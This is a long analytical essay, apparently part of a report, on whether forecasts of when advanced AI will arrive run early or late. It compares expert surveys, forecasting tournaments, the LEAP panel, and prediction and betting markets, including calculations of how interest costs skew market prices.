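The respondents are experts in AI, but few have any practice at forecasting. This makes their answers noisier without pushing them in an obvious direction. The median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years suggest that many people chose round numbers, and somebody who wrote "20" may have had 15 or 30 in mind. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind, as a weakness of expert surveys. An anchor can be too early or too late. Respondents also lose nothing by being wrong, so they have little reason to spend long on an answer, but rushing doesn't clearly make their forecasts earlier or later.

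Out-of-date knowledge is more likely to make forecasts too late than too early. A researcher who works on one narrow problem may not have tried the newest systems, and will underestimate them if they have improved faster than expected. Todd found that AI experts expected too little progress over 18 months, which supports this. Publishing delays have a similar effect on readers. The answers from December 2024 came out 21 months later, so treating 2042 as researchers' current view leaves out what they have learned since. If progress in those months was faster than they expected, their current date would be earlier.

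Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 when the 2023 survey asked about HLMI directly. Allowing for acceleration would widen the gap, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Even so, the gap is not good evidence that the HLMI date is biased late, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and so has to wait for the slowest area. If a typical area needs 19 years, the slowest could easily need 24 or more.

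Some researchers may expect a breakthrough to arrive too soon. In the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have held both views. The timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict, and people who count on one within five years may well be too early. The poll was small and its target is easier than HLMI, so it is only weak evidence of this bias.

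Professional motives could also bias answers in either direction. A scientist whose bold prediction fails may look foolish, which is a reason to give a late date. An early date makes the field seem more important and may help attract funding. Both motives should be weaker in these surveys than in public statements, because the answers are published without names. Without a measurement of either, there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

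### Testing the surveys on nearer milestones

Some of the survey's other forecasts can be checked long before HLMI. In 2023 the team asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and building a payment website from scratch. For 33 of them, the combined forecast was at least a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years.

A fair way to test a survey for bias is to add up the probabilities it gave for AI being able to do each task by today, then compare the total with the number of tasks AI can now do. If the survey gave each of 30 tasks a 30% chance by now, about nine should be feasible. Fifteen would suggest that the survey's dates were too late, and three that they were too early, though one general advance can make many tasks feasible at once, so they don't amount to 30 separate tests. Looking only at the tasks AI can already do, and counting how many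 arrived before their median dates, would make even an unbiased survey's dates look too late. Many of the medians are still in the future, and any of those tasks that AI can already do must have arrived early.

The survey treats a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could make a system do it within a year, even if no lab chooses to. A demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it isn't, so it is easier to show that a forecast date was too late than that it was too early.

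The team also kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, including any that AI could arguably do already. A gamma curve gives no probability to dates before the survey, so even a completed task gets a median in the future. This error always makes the forecast too late. It can matter for tasks that were feasible or nearly feasible at the time, but it does not affect the forecasts for HLMI.

Researchers have revised these forecasts in different directions. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones, while the HLMI date became earlier. Some of the delay occurred because a median forecast normally moves later as time passes without the event, so it doesn't show that the 2016 forecasts were too early. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI date moved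 13 years earlier. A one-year shift in near-term tasks hardly justifies such a large revision, so either the 2022 date was much too late for other reasons or researchers overreacted in 2023.

Mathematics could provide a much stronger test. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which puts the mathematical milestones around 2050. An early sign that this gap might be too wide came in 2024. In April, the AI Index, an annual review of the field, still placed AI behind humans in competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems have known solutions, so this result doesn't settle when AI will solve open ones. If an AI system solved a major open problem in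 2026 and mathematicians confirmed the proof, the median forecast for that milestone would have been more than 20 years too late. Confirmation would matter because long proofs often contain errors that only careful checking reveals, so a company's announcement alone would not be enough. Even a confirmed proof would be little evidence of progress in surgery or house wiring, which HLMI also requires.

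### Why the direction depends on the question

The 56-year gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the automation of all occupations shows how much the direction of bias can vary within one survey. The team randomly assigned respondents to each question, so enthusiasm for AI, missing company researchers and low response rates should affect both samples about equally. These biases could shift both dates, but they can't easily explain the gap between them.

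If both questions describe the same event and it becomes feasible in 2060, the HLMI date of 2042 is 18 years too early and the occupations date of 2098 is 38 years too late. The two errors are in the same direction only if the event comes before 2042, when both dates are too late, or after 2098, when both are too early. Evidence that researchers' forecasts are too late on one question therefore doesn't establish that they are too late on the other.

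The order of the questions suggests one explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The HLMI question has no such exercise, so people who answer it may picture typical tasks and overlook the word "every", which would make their date too early. The exercise could also lead people to think about regulation and customers' preferences, even though the survey tells them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. That would make the occupations date too late.

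Another difference is that only the HLMI question tells researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption. This assumption should make the HLMI date earlier, but it could explain most of the gap only if researchers thought a major disruption was very likely.

The occupations date is also unusually unstable. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%. With such a split, a small change in the size of either group can move the median by decades. The HLMI answers also vary widely but don't fall into two such groups, so their median is more stable, though not necessarily more accurate.

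People who hear about the survey second-hand usually get only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or for the automation of all occupations. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

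## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most people who answer AI Impacts' surveys have little practice at forecasting, and they lose nothing by being wrong. Organisers of forecasting tournaments and expert panels try to fix both problems by recruiting people with good forecasting records alongside specialists, asking questions that will have clear answers, and scoring the forecasts. This should reduce noise, but it hasn't removed bias. On questions about AI that have already resolved, good forecasters have mostly underestimated progress.

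### Why good forecasters start from the status quo

Superforecasters earn the title in tournaments, where organisers compare everyone's probabilities with what happened. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), only about 1.5% of tournament volunteers qualify. The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Pooled forecasts scored 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

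A typical political question is whether a leader will lose office, or a war will start, before some date. A skilled generalist first looks for a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in similar cases, and then adjusts it for the news. If similar governments fall in 5% of years, a bad week in parliament might justify raising the probability to 10%, but rarely to 50%. This works because most political crises pass without anyone losing office.

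Predicting stability fails when politics breaks with the past. Mounk argues in *Here's Why Experts Keep Being Wrong About the Future* that political scientists repeatedly overestimated stability and so failed to foresee Brexit and the rise of Donald Trump. But if such breaks are rare, a forecaster who always predicts stability can miss every one and still score well.

With a technology that improves exponentially, large changes aren't rare. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled in the past year, from 1 to 2, and that we want to know when it will reach 32. A forecaster who expects no change will say never. One who expects the same absolute gain each year will draw a straight line, and one who expects the same proportional gain will draw an exponential. If $D$ is the doubling time and $r$ is the threshold divided by today's value, the waiting times are

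$$t_{\text{line}} = 2D(r-1), \qquad t_{\text{exp}} = D\log_2 r$$

Here $r$ is 16 and $D$ is one year, so the straight-line forecast is 30 years and the exponential forecast is four. Even the exponential forecast is too long if the doubling time is shrinking. If each doubling took a quarter less time than the one before, the measure would reach 32 in about two years.

Staying close to the status quo biases a forecast late only while exponential growth continues or accelerates. If growth levels off, extending the exponential gives a date that is too early, and a forecaster who stays close to the status quo will do better.

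### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of these habits on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then joined an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They had incentives to be accurate and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

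By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
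| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts that all four would happen. At the other extreme, if all four would have happened together or not at all, the chance would be no higher than the lowest probability in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Even on this second assumption, which is more favorable to the forecasters, both groups gave too little weight to fast progress, and superforecasters gave it less than experts did.

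In the same tournament, forecasts on the climate questions erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year, the experts' was 0.60, and the true figure was 0.01.

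On both climate questions, as on AI, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better results on AI might therefore reflect a general tendency for specialists to expect a lot of progress in the technology they study, rather than special insight.

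The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts on short-run questions with two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

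Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests, but the group that underestimated it most was not always the same. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional superforecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and they underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated it again in his follow-up contest for 2023, but experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had underestimated it more than experts. The evidence that both groups had a late bias on benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence that superforecasters had the larger one.

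A more direct test will come from the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Accuracy on the resolved questions doesn't show which group to believe, because participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Those estimates were mostly about catastrophes rather than dates, but the result is still a reason not to settle long-range disputes by deferring to whoever was most accurate in the short run.

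### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, these are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

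The mix of professions on a panel seems to have little effect on its forecasts. When the institute compared the four groups of experts in pairs, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than computer scientists, and people from industry were not clearly more bullish. This is only weak evidence about staff at the five leading AI companies, because just 20 of the panelists from industry worked for one of them.

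The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals are changing their minds, which Sarma and colleagues note could help separate real updates from noise. Panelists have twice rated the impact they expect AI to have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The rise is consistent with the earlier forecasts being too cautious, but it is a single revision over nine months, and 74% of participants changed their rating by no more than a point.

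#### What the 2050 date means

Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a system must meet the cost limit and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

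Including the 20% chance of no arrival before 2100 moves the experts' median to around 2057. It would move the superforecasters' median to around 2054 if their curve has the same shape as the experts'. The correction is smaller when arrival before 2100 is more likely. With a 95% chance instead of 80%, the experts' unconditional median would be only about a year and a half later than their conditional one.

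The question also asks when a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists, which can be later than when AGI arrives. A panelist who would accept that AGI exists in 2040, but who thinks most colleagues would not agree until 2043, should answer 2043. A majority could in principle accept AGI too early, but the demanding definition gives doubters plenty to dispute. Any such delay is a target mismatch rather than a bias in the panel, because it comes from reading a date for agreement as a date for AGI. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be. The panel's schedule ends in 2028, so respondents who give later dates have to imagine the vote.

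An earlier question caused a different problem. Panelists forecast what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the world in 2030, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a vote share isn't a probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording. The 2026 AGI question avoids this flaw because it asks for a probability.

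#### The panel's short-run forecasts

The same 2026 survey asked about time horizons, which measure the length of software task that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, the research organisation METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the survey opening, and with more than seven months left in the year, the longest horizon had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two.

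The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. If it takes until 2030, each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, and there could be good reasons for a slowdown, but we would also expect this answer from forecasters who see a fast trend and don't trust it to last.

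The panel also forecast slow progress on other benchmarks. In its first three rounds, only 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

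Superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI, although they leaned towards slower progress in the panel's first rounds. Both groups expect about 20 years between the two events. Their AGI forecasts therefore depend mostly on what happens after AI can do a day's programming work, and their record on benchmarks doesn't test that part of the forecast.

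### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey by AI Digest bears on whether people who already believed in fast progress would have done better. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked its followers around the start of 2025 to forecast that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

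| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
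| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those from the 2022 tournament. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points below the result. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so part of the error came from misjudging companies' behaviour rather than AI's abilities. Others hadn't extended the existing trend.

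The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the one made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors roughly cancelled when Epoch AI combined the answers. Respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead, compared with up to three years for the tournament's resolved questions, so any mistake about the rate of progress had less time to grow.

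Economic forecasts were worse, with revenue nearly double the median prediction. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion. Just 58% of the respondents who gave an 80% range for revenue included the true value, compared with more than 85% for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. Public concern, by contrast, grew much less than respondents expected.

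The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts is weak evidence for HLMI by 2030. Respondents who expected HLMI later than that forecast the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still give a late date for HLMI because they doubt that the tests capture most real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high scores imply than about how fast scores will rise.

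Even the best performers in this survey could underestimate AI progress the following year. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, finished third. In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year, and by February she had written in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

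### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, whose October 2026 comparison ranked superforecasters and the public as the slowest groups, is a member of the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above most of the panel's forecasts. He puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025, which is higher than the institute's figure for GPT-5.2, but the two may not be comparable because the test's problems change over time. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track. Three of his formal forecasts were still within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed were much too slow.

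Todd explains that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, and that he often chose a number halfway between the two. This was reasonable, because if each trend had an even chance of continuing, the halfway forecast would be too slow in half of the possible futures and too fast in the other half. The faster trend continued, which made many forecasts wrong at once, but this counts as only one piece of evidence that such forecasts are biased.

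His other reason was that he had underestimated small gains at low scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. This is the straight-line error, which makes forecasts too late whenever low scores are growing exponentially. Todd says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025, and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

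Mathematics produced the largest misses. In LEAP's early rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, but mathematicians hadn't yet validated it when Todd wrote. If the proof holds, it will be strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. The benchmark scores support Todd's claim of a broad underestimate even if the proof fails.

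The comparison is a limited measure of bias because Todd chose which forecasts to examine. He had already argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his selection could favour cases where slower forecasts failed. The LEAP panel's forecasts are less open to this objection, because the panelists recorded them in advance and the institute itself had reported that they underestimated the pace of progress.

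Todd's results also differ by stage. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But Todd and most of the others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

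## Prediction platforms and betting markets

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, prediction platforms are open to anyone, and they differ in what forecasters can lose. Metaculus users stake nothing and earn points for accuracy, Manifold users bet play money, and traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% chance. That reading leaves out the interest traders lose while their money is locked up and the possibility that a dollar will be worth more or less after AGI arrives.

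### What the questions ask

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. An early version of its rules, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a Turing test, score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), includes robotic skills and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio.

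In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Many presumably answered both, so most of the three-year gap probably comes from the difference between the tests.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question, and in April 2026 its expected year was 2036. This is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull well past the median. In June 2026 the quartiles on Metaculus were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041. A lognormal curve fitted roughly to those dates and cut off at 2100 has a mean of about 2039. Manifold's mean is therefore three years later than the Metaculus median but about three years earlier than this estimate of the Metaculus mean, so Manifold's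 traders may have expected AGI sooner than Metaculus users did. The Information describes 2036 as the even-odds date among Manifold traders, which would be a mistake if the figure came from this market.

The real-money contracts depend on company announcements. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare displays two of Kalshi's markets. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves YES if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. *When will any company achieve AGI?* resolves YES if any company makes such an announcement, but the company must explicitly say that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. The Information reports that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year.

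| Platform | What has to happen | Forecast | Given in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, none physical | Median September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Manifold | Same as the row above | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 |
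| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 |

In June 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. Linear interpolation between the Metaculus quartiles for that month gives only about a 30% chance of a general AI system by the same date. Both could be right, because a company can announce AGI at any time, and an announcement by an obscure start-up would count. Criteria that are easy to check are often narrower than the ability people care about, so AI meets them sooner. Anyone who treats such a date as a forecast of transformative AI will expect it too early, but that error comes from target mismatch and isn't evidence for or against bias among the traders.

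Some narrow rules have the opposite effect. The early version of the weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and few developers have reason to follow that limit. A system could have the required ability long before anyone demonstrates it under those conditions.

The lower quartile for the weak question was 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of the forecast. This suggests that users gave roughly a 25% chance that somebody had already announced a qualifying system. The early rules allow for this, because they date success from the first public description of a system, even if the judges only accept it later. Alternatively, some users may not have updated old forecasts.

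### The cost of locked-up money

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if an event happens, the true probability is 10%, and a bank would pay 4% interest. The platform pays nothing on deposits. Over five years, a dollar in the bank grows to $G = 1.04^5 \approx 1.217$ dollars. A trader who cares only about the expected return will buy YES at price $x$ if $xG < p$, where $p$ is the true probability. A NO contract costs $1 - x$, so the same trader will buy it if $(1-x)G < 1-p$. Nobody gains by correcting a price in the range

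$$\frac{p}{G} \le x \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{G}$$

If the true probability is 10%, the range runs from about 8 to 26 cents. A trader who knows that a price of 20 cents is twice the true probability still does better by leaving the money in the bank.

The range is always about 18 cents wide over five years, but its position around the true probability changes. A price that is too high overstates the chance of arrival by the deadline, which is an early bias, and a price that is too low has a late bias.

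| True probability | Uncorrected prices | Room for early bias | Room for late bias | Room for late bias if YES pays halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8–26 cents | 16.0 points | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 41–59 cents | 8.9 points | 8.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 74–92 cents | 1.8 points | 16.0 points | 8.4 points |

The last column covers contracts that pay as soon as the event happens, as an announcement market can. If the event typically happens halfway through the five years, a winning YES buyer gets the money back after two and a half years, while a NO buyer still has to wait until the deadline. Early payment therefore cuts the possible late bias by about half and leaves the possible early bias unchanged.

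The price can settle anywhere between these limits, depending on who wants to bet. Each pair of YES and NO contracts costs a dollar and eventually pays a dollar, so traders as a group lose the interest they could have earned on that money. Those who trade anyway must disagree with each other, enjoy betting or have some other reason to hold the contract. If AI enthusiasts are the keenest bettors, they can hold the YES price near the top of its range even when transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in time.

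If the platform pays the same interest as the bank, the range disappears. If it pays 3% on the amount staked and the bank pays 4%, the range for the 10% event shrinks to about 9.5–15 cents. Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was priced at 44% with about 3.7 years to run. If traders earned nothing on their stakes, and YES typically paid halfway through, the true probability could be anywhere from about 35% to 47%. For the contract on an announcement before 2027, priced at 15%, the range would be less than three points wide because the deadline was close.

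Manifold's play money can't earn bank interest, but traders who lock it up in a long-term bet can't use it for quicker ones. Metaculus users can forecast as many questions as they like without tying up any money, so this source of error doesn't affect their forecasts.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI arrives

Another effect can make prices too low. Suppose everyone is so much richer after transformative AI arrives that an extra dollar is worth only half as much to a trader. A YES contract pays only in worlds where AI has arrived, but the buyer gives up the price in every world. If $m$ is the relative value of a dollar after arrival, and we ignore interest, the buyer breaks even when

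$$pm = x(pm + 1 - p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = m \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The market odds are the true odds multiplied by $m$. A true probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If $m$ is one half, the market odds are 3 to 14, so the contract trades near 18 cents. Someone who reads this price as an 18% chance will expect transformative AI to arrive later than the true probability implies.

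A halving is a large assumption. The median forecast on Metaculus is that the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Suppose growth jumps to that rate immediately instead of staying at 3%, and that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income. Five years later, people are about 23% richer than they would otherwise have been, $m$ is about 0.81, and a true probability of 30% trades near 26%. This suggests an error of four points rather than twelve, but the estimate is rough at best because only 35 people had answered the Metaculus question.

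The effect could be reversed for people who expect to lose their jobs. They might value a dollar more after AGI and buy YES as insurance, which would push the price up and make the implied date too early. Metaculus users expect only 39.7% of the US working-age population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years, though just 28 people had answered. But people with enough savings to move a market are more likely to gain from an AI boom, so the overall bias is probably towards dates that are too late.

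This effect should also be weak in existing markets. An announcement by OpenAI doesn't make anyone richer by itself, so $m$ could be close to 1 when the contract pays. The effect would be much stronger for a contract on an economic transformation.

Lost interest and a fall in the value of money after transformative AI arrives can bias market prices in opposite directions. For a five-year contract with a true probability of 30%, lost interest alone stops traders from correcting prices between 25 and 42 cents, so most of the possible error is towards early dates. If a dollar is also worth half as much after arrival, the range moves down to 15–32 cents, and nearly all of the possible error is towards late dates.

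### Thin trading, manipulation and participation

When few people trade, a price can stay wherever the last trader left it. This adds noise without favouring early or late dates, although when arrival is unlikely, the price can be too high by more than it can be too low. The Information reports nearly $10 million of bets in a week on OpenAI's latest model. Such bets don't take years to settle, so the interest traders lose on their stakes does little to deter them.

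A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. A company that wanted AGI to seem close could buy YES, and a rival or critic could buy NO. Other traders would normally profit by betting against the manipulator, but they have no reason to while the price stays within the uncorrected range. OpenAI could go further and make the announcement that the contract depends on. Companies that raise money on the promise of AGI gain more from high prices than from low ones, so a bias toward early dates is more likely, though this argument is based only on motive.

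People who choose to forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than the average forecaster. 80,000 Hours thinks this affects Metaculus, and compares two other groups that forecast AGI using the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who are much more interested in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the difference.

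Self-selection therefore probably makes Metaculus dates earlier than those of forecasters in general, but it may not make them earlier than the truth. Forecasters in general have underestimated recent AI progress, and AI Digest's followers, who were also self-selected, forecast most benchmarks fairly well. Self-selection could be offsetting part of a late bias that most forecasters share.

Metaculus rewards come late, since the general AI question can stay open until December 2199. In theory, this delay can favour early dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in two years and a 50% chance of arriving in 20, and will receive a logarithmic score when it arrives. If they value points 4% less for each year of waiting, they maximise their expected reward by reporting a 67% chance of the early date, though few people are likely to do this calculation.

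A more realistic problem is neglect, because a forecaster who expects to wait years for a score has little reason to revisit an old answer. The old forecast is too late if news has since made AGI look closer, and too early if news has made it look further off. Late rewards therefore don't bias forecasts in a consistent direction.

### Why a later median doesn't prove early bias

In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a general AI system was January 2032. The median has since shifted by years, both earlier and later. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance of arrival by the start of 2032, estimated by linear interpolation between the published quartiles.

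| Forecast made in | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Chance by start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 50% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 55% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 42% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 | 43% |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | 55% |

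Between February and October 2025, the median moved 38 months later. Eight months without AGI would account for roughly eight to twelve months of that move even if the forecasters were unbiased, depending on the shape of their probability distributions. The rest must come from news, from the roughly 300 people who joined the question, or from forecasters correcting mistakes, so the move alone doesn't show that the earlier date was too optimistic.

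Forecasters moved their median date later between February and October 2025. Even if they were trying to correct a mistake, they may have moved away from the truth. By October 2026 the median had become 31 months earlier. If this latest date is about right, the February 2025 forecast was nearly right and the October 2025 forecast was more than two years too late. Forecasters also moved the date later during a period when Todd found that AI was progressing faster than most of them expected.

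Over the whole period, the crowd's estimate of the chance of arrival by 2032 rose from 50% to about 55%, which is slight evidence that its early forecasts were biased late. But this rise is small compared with the swings in between. Those swings suggest that the crowd overreacts to news, or that its active members keep changing, more than that it has a steady bias.

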